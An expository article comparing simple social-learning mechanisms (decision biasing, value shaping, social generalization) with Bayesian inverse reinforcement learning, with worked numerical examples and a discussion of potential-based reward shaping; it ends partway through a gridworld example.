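# Learning from a demonstrator without modelling its mind: simple social cues versus inverse reinforcement learning

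## What can a learner take from watching someone act?

Social learning is learning from the behaviour of other agents, alongside or in place of the learner's own trial and error. Children learn this way when they watch adults cook, and engineers use it to train machines when real-world practice would cost too much. The agent the learner watches is called the demonstrator, and usually has some skill or knowledge that the learner lacks.

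A learner can use a demonstrator's behaviour in two broad ways. The first is to copy what the demonstrator does, or to treat the demonstrator's choices as a sign that those choices are good, without considering the reasons for them. The second is to infer from the behaviour what the demonstrator wants, and sometimes what the demonstrator believes. Psychologists call this mentalizing, or theory of mind. One mathematical form of it is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's aims from its actions. Copying seems to need little computation, while inference seems to teach the learner more, and much of the research on social learning concerns how far these impressions are true.

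### The parts of a decision

Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, use an example from the kitchen. Someone watches a friend bake baguettes. As the loaves go into the oven, the friend pours boiling water into a skillet on the bottom rack. The watcher can do the same the next time they bake, or they can try to work out what the water is for. (It makes steam, and steam gives bread a crunchy crust.)

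Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from the consequences of its actions to gain reward, has terms that describe this scene. A state is the agent's situation, here a hot oven with loaves ready and an empty skillet below. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as pouring in the water or leaving the skillet dry. The agent's transition model is its beliefs about which state follows from which action, usually written B(s′ | s, a), the probability it assigns to arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In this case, the friend believes that boiling water produces steam and that steam affects the crust.

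The reward function, R(s), expresses what the agent is after as a number for each state or outcome. Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, a review of formal models in the field, separates reward from value. People want rewards for their own sake, while anything at all can have value so long as it eventually brings reward. Nobody enjoys a skillet of boiling water for itself, but pouring it has value because of the crust that follows. The value function, Q(s, a), is the total future reward that the agent expects from taking action a in state s. For a single choice with nothing to come after it, the value is an average of the rewards of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

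Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) × R(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Suppose the friend gives a crunchy crust a reward of 10 and a soft one a reward of 4, and believes a loaf has an 80 per cent chance of coming out crunchy with steam and 20 per cent without. Pouring the water is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 to her. Leaving the skillet dry is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2.

Her policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. Under this policy, she pours the water nearly every time she bakes baguettes.

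### Two ways to learn a value, and a rule for choosing

An agent that calculates values as in the example above is planning, and this kind of learning is model-based because it relies on a transition model. The computation that planning requires grows quickly. Cushman points out that to value a chess move this way, a player would have to follow every reply, and every reply to that reply, until each imagined line ended in checkmate.

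A model-free learner skips all that and keeps a running record of how well each action has turned out. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, a simulation study of social learning, use a standard version of the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the gap between the learner's new estimate and its old one. The new estimate is the reward R plus γ times the value of the best action available in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces that value because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the learner closes in one step. If a baker values pouring the water at 2, gets a crunchy loaf worth 10 and has a learning rate of 0.5, there is no later value to add because the baking is over. The new value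 is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6, calculated without any information about steam.

A model-based learner must learn its transition model, and it can use a similar rule to do so. After each action, it raises the probability it assigns to the state that followed and lowers the probabilities of the other states, each by a fixed fraction of the error.

The two kinds of learner respond differently to change. Suppose the baker now wants soft, chewy bread, so a soft crust is worth 10 and a crunchy one 4. The planner recalculates, finds that leaving the skillet dry is worth 8.8 and pouring water 5.2, and switches to the dry skillet before baking another loaf. The model-free baker still has a high stored value for pouring water, and keeps pouring until enough disappointing loaves have lowered that value.

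Values do not settle what an agent will do, since people and animals do not pick the best option every time. The most common way to turn values into a policy is the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s.

The inverse temperature, β, controls how closely choices follow values. With two options, only the difference between their values matters. COSMOS Summer School's *Tutorial 2*, a teaching page on models of individual and social learning, includes a plot in which the chance of choosing an option rises as its advantage grows. In the friend's case the difference is 3.6. At β = 0 she ignores it and pours the water half the time. At β = 0.1 she pours it 59 per cent of the time, and at β = 1, 97 per cent. One dry skillet is therefore weak evidence of what a baker values, because even a baker who values the steam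 will sometimes go without it.

### What shows and what stays hidden

Someone watching a friend bake bread can see the state and the action. If they stay until the loaves come out, they can also see the outcome, including the crust. They cannot see the friend's reward function, which includes how much she cares about the crust, or her beliefs about steam, or the values she computes from her reward function and beliefs.

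*Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) distinguishes four things a learner might take from watching someone act. In policy imitation, the learner copies the action without understanding its causes, for example by pouring boiling water into a skillet when baking baguettes. In value inference, the learner concludes that the action is worth a good deal to the demonstrator, still without knowing why. This is a little more useful than the bare action because the learner can weigh that value against something else, such as the bother of boiling a kettle. In reward inference, the learner works out what the demonstrator wants, which here is a crunchy crust. In belief inference, the learner works out how the demonstrator thinks the world works, which here is that water makes steam and steam makes the crust crunchy.

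A learner needs to know about both rewards and beliefs. Someone who knows only that the friend likes a crunchy crust still has to find out how to produce one. Knowing only what steam does to bread leaves open whether the friend wants that effect. Rewards and beliefs are also hard to distinguish by watching, because a friend who wanted a soft crust and wrongly believed that steam softens it would pour the water in exactly the same way.

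An older distinction, between imitation and emulation, cuts across this list. An imitator copies the demonstrator's actions, while an emulator pursues the demonstrator's goal by whatever means suit the learner. An imitator pours water into a skillet. An emulator might spray the loaves instead, and would skip the water when baking something soft. Cushman compares imitation and emulation to the two kinds of individual learning. Imitation resembles model-free learning, except that the learner repeats someone else's past successes instead of its own. Emulation resembles planning, because both rely on understanding why the actions succeed.

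### Does more flexibility cost more?

Wu and colleagues propose that each of the four strategies trades off computation against flexibility. Copying an action takes little computation, but the copied action fits only the circumstances in which the learner saw it. Inferring rewards and beliefs takes more, but the learner can combine the result with other knowledge. For example, a learner who knows about steam and knows that a spray bottle makes a mist can combine the two into a method nobody has shown them.

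If that is right, a sensible learner should not always look for the deepest explanation. Vélez and colleagues give the examples of a first-time baker and a novice operator of an expensive MRI scanner. Both learners have entirely practical goals, yet they do best to copy the procedure exactly.

The proposal's claim about flexibility follows fairly directly from what the four things are. Its claim about effort is an empirical one about minds, and there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, tested one consequence of it. If emulation takes effort, people should save it for occasions when a good choice earns more. In earlier experiments, people learning alone did show this pattern, doing more model-based planning when the stakes were higher, provided that planning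 increased their reward.

Participants in the new experiment played a fishing game with three boats and three kinds of fish. Each boat mostly caught one kind and occasionally another, and participants knew these odds. Only one kind of fish earned points at any time, and the valuable kind changed every six or seven days of play. Participants did not know which kind was valuable, but they watched a demonstrator who did and who always took the best boat available. They could see the demonstrator's boat and catch, but not the reward.

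Copying and inference lead to different choices in the first days of each block of play. Suppose boats A, B and C catch the valuable fish 80, 20 and 0 per cent of the time, and only two boats are free on any day. The participant sees the demonstrator take B over C, then A over C, then B over C again, and must then choose between A and B. A participant who copies will take B, which the demonstrator chose most often and most recently. A participant who has worked out which fish the demonstrator wants will take A.

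Levy and colleagues analysed data from 226 participants. On average, 62 per cent of a participant's choices on these test days fitted emulation. The valuable fish was worth ten times as much in half of the blocks as in the others, but this made no detectable difference to how often people emulated (p = .84).

So people did not limit their use of emulation according to the effort it took, at least in this game. The result leaves open whether emulation takes much effort at all. An emulator has to work out the goal and then plan a way to reach it, but the experimenters had given participants the transition model, which removed most of the planning. Levy and colleagues think it plausible that inferring a simple desire from a choice was too easy for people to bother avoiding, and they suggest repeating the test with a more complicated reward or a less obvious link between boats and fish. They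 also cite two lines of research that cast doubt on the idea that emulation always demands more than imitation. In some studies, people register what others see or think without trying to, even when it is irrelevant to the task. In comparisons between species, non-human primates mostly emulate, while faithful copying of fine detail is characteristic of humans.

In their simulations, an emulator did much better than an imitator that gradually builds up a value for each boat, but only when the valuable fish changed at a moderate rate, roughly every five to ten days. In a stable lake the imitator had time to learn the right boats, and in a very unstable one neither strategy was reliable.

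### Two research traditions

In mentalizing accounts of social learning, the learner infers the hidden goals and beliefs behind a person's behaviour. It uses a causal model of how a rational person turns goals and beliefs into actions, and favours those that best explain what it has seen. Cushman considers this the most significant contribution of Bayesian methods to social psychology so far. He also grants that the exact calculations are too demanding to carry out except in special cases, so much work goes into finding approximations.

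Researchers on cultural evolution, who study how skills and customs spread and accumulate in populations, start with simple social cues. These are observable facts about other people, such as what they chose or how well they did, which a learner can use without inferring anyone's mental state. Rules based on such cues include copying successful people and copying people of high standing. Researchers in this tradition judge a rule by its effect on long-term survival and reproduction in a population, as in the analyses of *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, and give little weight to the payoff of any single decision. A rule can therefore be good by this standard even if it sometimes leads a learner to a bad choice.

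History offers some support for the idea that useful practices can spread without anyone understanding why they work. Vélez and colleagues give the example of cinchona bark, which people used against malaria for centuries before anyone isolated quinine, its active ingredient. The friend in the kitchen may likewise pour the water because her own teacher did. If so, a watcher who assumes she has a theory of steam is making up a reason she never had. The made-up reason may still be useful, because it gives the watcher a causal idea to test and improve. Vélez and colleagues therefore see copying and inference as complementary, with faithful copying preserving a practice until somebody finds an explanation for it.

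Keßler and colleagues bring the cultural-evolution view into reinforcement learning. Some of their simulated learners use decision biasing, which means they lean towards the demonstrator's choices when they act. Others use value shaping, which means they raise their own values for the actions they see the demonstrator take. None of them infers a reward or a belief. The study includes no IRL learner for comparison, so its results bear on what simple cues can achieve, but not on whether inference would have done better.

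## How can a learner use a demonstrator's choices without asking why they were made?

Decision biasing acts on the learner's policy, while value shaping acts on its values. A third mechanism, social generalization, lets the learner use the demonstrator's result along with its own rewards. The three differ in how long one demonstration affects the learner, and therefore in how much harm a bad demonstration can do.

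Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. Each choice gives an immediate reward and has no later consequences. The learner has tried neither option and values both at 0. It chooses by the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 3. Because both values are equal, it picks A half the time at the start. It then watches a demonstrator pick A eight times and B twice. The learner sees the choices but not the rewards.

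### Leaning towards the observed choice

A learner that uses decision biasing mixes two policies:

π(a) = (1 − ω) × own(a) + ω × social(a)

Here own(a) is the probability of choosing option a based on the learner's own values, and social(a) is the probability suggested by other agents' behaviour. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much others' behaviour influences the learner's choice. With a single demonstrator, the social policy gives probability 1 to the option the demonstrator just chose. If the learner has no preference between A and B and ω is 0.3, seeing the demonstrator choose A raises the learner's probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. Seeing the demonstrator choose B would lower it to 0.35.

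The same rule can also be written as a step that moves the probability of choosing the demonstrated option towards 1. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared several models of imitation with the choices people made between pairs of symbols. They write decision biasing as π(d) ← π(d) + α × [1 − π(d)], where d is the option the demonstrator chose. If α = 0.3 and both options start out equally likely, this again gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

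When there are several people to watch, the social policy can depend on how many chose each option. Tump, Deffner and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, a review of models of individuals in groups, give this version for two options:

social(A) = n(A)^θ / [n(A)^θ + n(B)^θ]

The numbers n(A) and n(B) count the group members who chose each option last time, and the exponent θ controls how strongly the learner responds to a majority. Suppose the learner watches ten people choose once each, and eight of them take A. At θ = 1 the social policy matches their proportions and gives A a probability of 0.8. This rises to 0.94 at θ = 2 and falls to 0.67 at θ = 0.5. If the learner has no preference of its own and gives the social policy a weight of 0.3, its overall probability of picking A is 0.59 at θ = 1, 0.63 at θ = 2 and 0.55 at θ =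 0.5.

All of this is temporary because the learner's values are still 0. The next time it chooses without a fresh demonstration, it again picks A half the time. In the simplest version, only the latest demonstration counts, so the earlier entries in the eight-to-two record have no effect. Najar and colleagues also tried versions in which demonstrations build up when several come in a row. Eight demonstrations of A in a row would then raise the learner's chance of picking A from 50 to 97 per cent, but this build-up is also short-lived because it never enters the learner's values.

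A biased choice can still have a lasting effect through the reward the learner then receives. Suppose the demonstration leads it to try A, which gives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3 for its own rewards, Q(A) rises to 0.3, and the learner will pick A 71 per cent of the time without the demonstrator's help. If A gives no reward, Q(A) stays at 0 and the learner again chooses evenly. The learner's lasting preference depends on its own reward, and the demonstration only affects what it tries. Keßler and colleagues use this indirect route in their simulated maze.

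### Raising the value of the observed choice

Value shaping puts the demonstration directly into the learner's values:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α × [1 − Q(d)]

This is the model-free learning rule for a single choice, with 1 in place of the reward. The learner updates its value for the demonstrator's chosen option as if it had chosen that option itself and received a reward of 1. Najar and colleagues therefore call the demonstrator's action a pseudo-reward.

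With α = 0.2, each demonstration of an option moves its value a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. The value of A rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49, and after n demonstrations it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The eight demonstrations of A bring Q(A) to 0.83, and the two of B bring Q(B) to 0.36. The difference is 0.47, so at an inverse temperature of 3 the softmax rule gives an 80 per cent chance of picking A.

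The demonstrator also picked A 80 per cent of the time, but the match is a coincidence. The learner would pick A 62 per cent of the time at an inverse temperature of 1, and 99 per cent of the time at 10. Value shaping passes on a preference, but how consistently the learner acts on it depends on the learner's own inverse temperature.

The learner keeps its preference after the demonstrator leaves, because Q(A) and Q(B) stay the same until the learner's own experience changes them. Value shaping can also affect a learner that has no decision to make. Najar and colleagues count this in its favour, since people and animals can learn by watching when they have no choice to bias.

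Under the symmetric rule, which best fitted people's choices in the experiments, the learner also lowers its value for the option the demonstrator did not pick, moving it a fraction α of the way towards −1. Later demonstrations then partly overwrite earlier ones, so their order matters. After two choices of B followed by eight of A, the learner picks A 99 per cent of the time, but after eight of A followed by two of B, it picks A 74 per cent of the time. Under the plain rule, the same ten choices lead to the same values in any order.

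Keßler and colleagues use another variant, in which each observed action adds a fixed bonus to the learner's value for that action. Repeated demonstrations can therefore raise the value without limit, whereas under the rule above each demonstration adds less as the value approaches 1 and cannot raise it past 1.

### When the demonstrator is wrong

Suppose A never gives a reward. Because of the demonstrations, the learner starts with a value of 0.83 for A, and its learning rate for its own rewards is 0.3. Q(A) falls to 0.58 after one try, 0.41 after two and 0.29 after three. Q(B) is still 0.36, so the learner now picks A slightly less than half the time. The learner corrects a mistake faster when it loses points. In Najar and colleagues' experiments, a bad outcome took away a point, and a single such loss would lower Q(A) from 0.83 to 0.28.

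Each try removes 30 per cent of the remaining boost. After ten tries, less than 3 per cent of the boost is left, and the learner's value for A reflects almost entirely the rewards A has given.

This correction works well only if the demonstrations stop or become rare. Suppose that each time the learner tries A and fails, it then sees the demonstrator pick A again. Each failure lowers Q(A) by 30 per cent, and each demonstration moves it a fifth of the way to 1. Q(A) ends up alternating between 0.32 and 0.45, on either side of Q(B), and never gets near its true value of 0. A learner in constant contact with a mistaken demonstrator can therefore keep part of the mistake indefinitely.

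The learner also has to try an option to find out its value. It tends to choose options it overrates, and so discovers the error, but it tends to avoid those it underrates. Under the symmetric rule, for example, Q(B) is −0.77 after two Bs and then eight As. If the average reward is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the learner soon brings Q(A) down to about 0.5, but it still picks B only about 2 per cent of the time. It will discover that B is better if it goes on long enough, but it may lose a good deal of reward first.

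Biasing avoids some of these problems because the demonstrator's choices are never used to update the learner's values. Tump and colleagues suggest that value shaping might speed up learning in stable environments, while biasing might work better when outcomes are more random, because learners still base their beliefs on their own experience. They call for simulations and group experiments to test this hypothesis.

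### Why a permanent bonus is more dangerous

The effect of a boosted value fades with experience because the learner still receives the true rewards, but a bonus added to the rewards themselves has a lasting effect. Suppose A gives an average reward of 0.4 and B gives 0.5. A learner that starts with too high a value for A will eventually learn that B is better. But if a programmer adds 0.2 to the reward every time the learner picks A, because a demonstrator once favoured it, Q(A) settles around 0.6 and Q(B) around 0.5, and further experience makes the learner more certain, wrongly, that A is better.

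Najar and colleagues describe value shaping as equivalent to an earlier model of advice-taking, in which recommended options earn an extra reward. They note that their experiments could not distinguish adding a reward from raising the option's value or the probability of choosing it, because the three are equivalent in a one-step task. They are right about the immediate effect on choice, but over many choices it matters when the learner receives the bonus. A bonus received from watching a demonstration stops when the demonstrations stop, while one received whenever the learner chooses the option continues indefinitely.

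In reinforcement learning, adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. It is attractive when the true reward comes only after a long series of actions, but it can badly misdirect the learner. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward along the way. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

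Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ(s), which gives each state a number. It might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then brings the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose kneaded dough has a potential of 2 and risen dough a potential of 5, and γ is 0.9. Letting the dough rise earns the baker 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Knocking it back to its earlier state costs 5 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2. A baker who lets the dough rise and knocks it back over and over gains nothing by it, unlike the cyclist riding in a loop.

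The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials between the first and last cancel. If the task goes on indefinitely, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. If the task ends, the designer can give the final state a potential of 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. It adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it cannot change how the policies rank.

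Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can lead the learner to a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potentials remain the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about which states follow from which actions. The permanent bonus for A does not come from a potential. A and B start from the same state and both end the task, so no potential over states could reward one more than the other.

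### Potentials as starting values

The link between potentials and copying comes from a result about initial values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which first appeared in 2003, Wiewiora (2011) compared a model-free learner that receives potential-based rewards as it learns with one that receives no extra reward but starts with values that are higher by the potential of each state.

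In the baking example, suppose the first learner starts with a value of 0 for every action. The second starts with 2 for every action on kneaded dough and 5 for every action on risen dough. Both let the dough rise, which brings no reward of its own. The first learner gets a shaping reward of 2.5 and expects nothing further, so its estimate of 0 is 2.5 too low. The second gets no reward but expects a future value of 5, discounted to 4.5, so its estimate of 2 is also 2.5 too low. Both learners therefore raise their value for letting the dough rise by the same amount.

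Wiewiora proved by induction that, if both learners have the same experiences, their values continue to differ by exactly the potential of the state at every later step. This potential is the same for every action in a state, and a softmax learner responds only to differences between action values, so the two learners behave identically.

A potential-based reward has the same effect as raising the learner's initial values, which experience gradually replaces. Similarly, once the demonstrator has gone, a value-shaping learner's boosted values serve as starting values for everything it learns afterwards. If the learner keeps trying every action and the true rewards don't change, standard results for model-free learning imply that the boost will not affect which actions it ends up preferring.

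Wiewiora's potentials do not match copying exactly, because they depend only on the state. Raising the values of A and B by the same amount would leave the learner choosing each 50 per cent of the time. A demonstration favours one action over another, so representing it requires a potential that also depends on the action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended the theory to such potentials.

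There is some disagreement about how widely the equivalence holds. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for it unrealistically strict, since both learners must go through the same sequence of samples. This is less restrictive than it sounds for a learner that stores a separate value for each action in each state and chooses by softmax. The two learners begin with the same choice probabilities, so any sequence of experiences is as likely for one as for the other. The equivalence is less certain for learners that must generalize over a continuous range of states, a case Wiewiora left open. Learners that plan may differ too, and the 2025 paper cites a proof that some forms of reward shaping make model-based learning more efficient.

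None of these results guarantees that the learner will find the best policy quickly. Wiewiora points out that in goal-finding tasks, starting values that are too low can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, search time stays polynomial if the starting values are too high, because whenever an action turns out worse than its starting value, the learner moves on to something it has not tried.

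Even a perfect potential may not help a learner much. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case where the potential of each state is its true value under the best policy. The shaped rewards are then 0 for the best actions and lower for all others. If a learner starts with all values at 0, the best action's value stays at 0 after the learner tries it, so the learner cannot distinguish it from untried actions. If the starting values are slightly below 0, the best action moves ahead of the others as soon as the learner tries it. Copying has a similar problem of scale. A boost of 0.2 to the demonstrator's choice has a large effect when the other actions are worth 0.1, but almost none when one of them is worth 50.

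### Learning from someone else's results

Sometimes the learner can also see how well the demonstrator's choice turned out. This is useful even when the two have different tastes, as long as their tastes are related. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, designed a task around this situation. Four people each search their own grid for squares with high rewards, and can see the others' choices and results. Neighbouring squares have similar rewards. The four grids are correlated, at about 0.6 in the main version, so the best squares tend to be in the same region for everyone, but one person's best square is usually not another's.

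Value shaping can use results as well as choices. In the version that Witt and colleagues tested, when the other person chooses a square, the learner moves its own value for that square part of the way towards the value indicated by the result. A good result raises the learner's value and a poor result lowers it, but the change applies only to that square.

Social generalization enters earlier, when the learner estimates what each square will pay. Witt and colleagues model this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity at many points from noisy measurements at a few of them, assuming that nearby points are similar. Suppose the learner has seen a single result, and measures rewards relative to the average square. If the uncertainty about an unseen square has a variance of 1, its estimate for any square is

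estimate = similarity / (1 + noise) × result

Similarity is 1 for the square where the result came from and falls with distance. At the scale Witt and colleagues built into their grids, it is 0.88 for an adjacent square. Noise is the variance of the error in the result. It comes only from the randomness of the environment when the result is the learner's own, and the learner adds an extra amount, called social noise, when the result is someone else's.

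For example, suppose the ordinary noise is 0.25 and the social noise is 1. If the learner itself earns 1 on a square, it estimates that square at 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and the neighbouring one at 0.71. If someone else earns 1 there, the two noises add up to 1.25 and the estimates are 0.44 and 0.39. The learner also remains less certain about the square, with a remaining variance of 0.56 after another person's result compared with 0.2 after its own. Learners in this model give extra weight to uncertain options, so they still have a reason to check someone else's discovery for themselves.

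Social generalization lets a learner benefit from a demonstrator without repeating the demonstrator's exact choice. After seeing a good result, a copier becomes more likely to pick that square, while a learner that generalizes also becomes more likely to pick the squares around it, where its own best option may be. The learner keeps its estimate from the demonstrator's result as evidence, but relies on it less as it collects more reliable results of its own. The method works only when the learner can see the demonstrator's results. In the example of A and B, the learner saw only choices, so social generalization would have left it at 50 per cent.

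Witt and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations to compare the mechanisms. In each generation, learners competed in groups of four, and the highest scorers passed on their strategies with occasional mutations. When two learners had the same rewards and one was an expert, value shaping and social generalization ended nearly tied, at 50 and 48 per cent of the population. When the rewards were only correlated, social generalization took over completely, even in populations that started without it. The social noise evolved to an average of about 3.2, where 0 would mean treating others' results as equal to one's own. Social generalization also fitted best in the experiments with people when the grids had this correlation.

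Treating a difference in taste as noise can mislead the learner, because noise averages out over repeated observations and a difference in taste does not. With the numbers above, eight results of 1 from the same person on the same square would raise the learner's estimate from 0.44 to 0.86, close to full trust. But if that person likes the square more than the learner does, all eight results have the same bias. To correct for this, the learner would have to track how far each person's rewards differ from its own, which the model cannot represent.

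### Copying more from those who agree

All three mechanisms include a number that sets how much the learner relies on others. The examples so far have kept it fixed, but a learner would do better to rely more on a skilled demonstrator than on an unskilled one. If the learner could see the demonstrator's results, it could judge skill from them. In Najar and colleagues' experiments, participants never saw what the demonstrator earned, yet they imitated a demonstrator who was right 80 per cent of the time more than one who was right 20 per cent.

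The explanation that Najar and colleagues propose is that learners use their own values to judge the demonstrator. The imitation rate α, which sets the size of each step in value shaping, starts at 0. After each demonstration the learner updates it:

α ← α + m × (τ − α)

The number τ is 1 if the demonstrator chose the option that the learner currently values most, and 0 otherwise. The rate m controls how quickly the learner's trust changes. The learner then applies value shaping with the new α. It only needs to compare the demonstrator's choice with its own preference, not model the demonstrator's goals, beliefs or past performance.

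Suppose m is 0.2 and the demonstrator agrees with the learner three times in a row. The imitation rate α rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. One disagreement lowers it to 0.39. In the long run, α fluctuates around the proportion of choices on which the two agree. If the learner has learned from its own rewards that A is better, α will average about 0.8 for a demonstrator who picks A 80 per cent of the time and about 0.2 for one who picks it 20 per cent of the time.

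The rule is only as reliable as the learner's own judgement. If the learner wrongly prefers B, these averages are reversed, and it copies most from a demonstrator who shares its mistake and least from one who could correct it.

The rule can also lead a complete beginner to count its own imitation as agreement with the demonstrator. When A and B both have a value of 0, whatever the demonstrator picks ties for the highest value, so τ is 1. If the demonstrator picks A, the learner raises both its trust in the demonstrator and its value for A. The next choice of A then counts as agreement, although the learner prefers A only because the demonstrator chose it. With m at 0.2, three demonstrations of A raise Q(A) to 0.2, then 0.49, then 0.74. At a fixed imitation rate of 0.2, three demonstrations would have raised it only to 0.49. The beginner is therefore more easily led than a learner that does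 not adjust its trust. Participants in the experiments were less exposed to this problem because they made their own choices, and saw the results, between demonstrations.

Najar and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an imitation rate of 0 is a simplification, since in many real situations other people are the main source of information. They tested a version with a variable starting rate but rejected it because the improvement in fit did not justify the extra parameter. The model also keeps a separate imitation rate for each pair of options, so a learner who has come to imitate a demonstrator on one pair starts again from 0 on the next.

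## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer what a demonstrator wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. The learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The sensory inputs matter because a hungry person who walks past a free meal may simply not have seen it.

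Inverse reinforcement learning appeals to engineers because doing a task well is often easier than writing down what makes a performance good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed against following distance, distance from the kerb and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify the reward for driving well.

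Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and looked for rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. The search is then a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

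### Scoring a possible reward

Ramachandran and Amir give each possible reward function a probability instead of choosing one. To do this, the learner needs to know how likely a demonstrator with a given reward would be to take each action. They use the Boltzmann choice model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β × Q\*(s, a′, R)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

This is the softmax rule again, but here the learner applies it to someone else. Q\*(s, a, R) is the total future reward the demonstrator would expect from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, if R were the true reward function. The inverse temperature β is the learner's assumption about how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the actions given a reward into the probability of the reward given the actions:

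P(R | actions) = P(actions | R) × P(R) / P(actions)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to R before watching. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward, not exploring, and follows one policy throughout. Under these assumptions, the learner can calculate P(actions | R) by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions.

The demonstrator in the earlier example picks A eight times and B twice. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that A gives a reward of 1 and B gives none, or the reverse, and finds them equally likely at first. It assumes an inverse temperature of 1. If only A gives a reward, the demonstrator picks A with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 per cent, and B with probability 27 per cent. If only B does, these figures are reversed. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is the rewarded option by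 e, about 2.72, and each choice of B divides them by e. After ten choices the odds are e⁸ / e² = e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

Each B cancels one A, so six As and no Bs would have given the same odds. In value shaping, by contrast, the two choices of B raised the learner's value for B. The order of the choices doesn't affect the inference, but the assumed inverse temperature strongly does. At β = 0.1 the same ten choices favour A by only 1.8 to 1, and at β = 3 by about 66 million to 1. A learner with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 that only B is rewarded would still favour B afterwards, by about 2.5 to 1.

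In a longer task the learner has to consider a reward for every state, and there are far too many combinations to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, explores them by small steps:

1. Propose a random set of rewards, one for each state, and find the best policy for them.
2. Change the rewards slightly. If the old policy is no longer the best, update it.
3. Use the resulting values to score the demonstrator's actions, and combine the score with the prior.
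4. Move to the new rewards if they are more probable than the old ones. If they are less probable, move only some of the time. For example, move one time in five if they are a fifth as probable.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited along the way.

The algorithm occasionally moves to a less probable set of rewards, which stops it from settling on a single explanation. Over a long run, it visits each set of rewards in proportion to its probability. It compares only two sets at a time, so it never has to calculate P(actions), which would require a sum over every possible set of rewards.

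The prior can include knowledge about the kind of task. If the task has a goal, for instance, the learner might expect a few states to have high rewards and the rest low ones. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. If the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near 0.

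Ramachandran and Amir compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. Some simulated demonstrators had stopped learning before they found the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately and produced better policies, even though its prior treated all rewards within a range as equally likely and the true rewards came from a bell curve. However, these demonstrators suited the Bayesian method because it allows for mistakes, while Ng and Russell's assumes perfect behaviour.

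### A path round a wall

A single choice between A and B requires no planning, but most behaviour does. Suppose a prize lies two steps east of the demonstrator, behind a wall. She can reach it by walking two steps north, two east and two south, along a passage where she can usually only go on or turn back. At the north-east corner, the passage also continues east to a chair two steps away. The learner knows the layout and must infer whether she wants the prize or the chair. She receives a reward of 10 for reaching her goal and −1 for each step, with no discounting.

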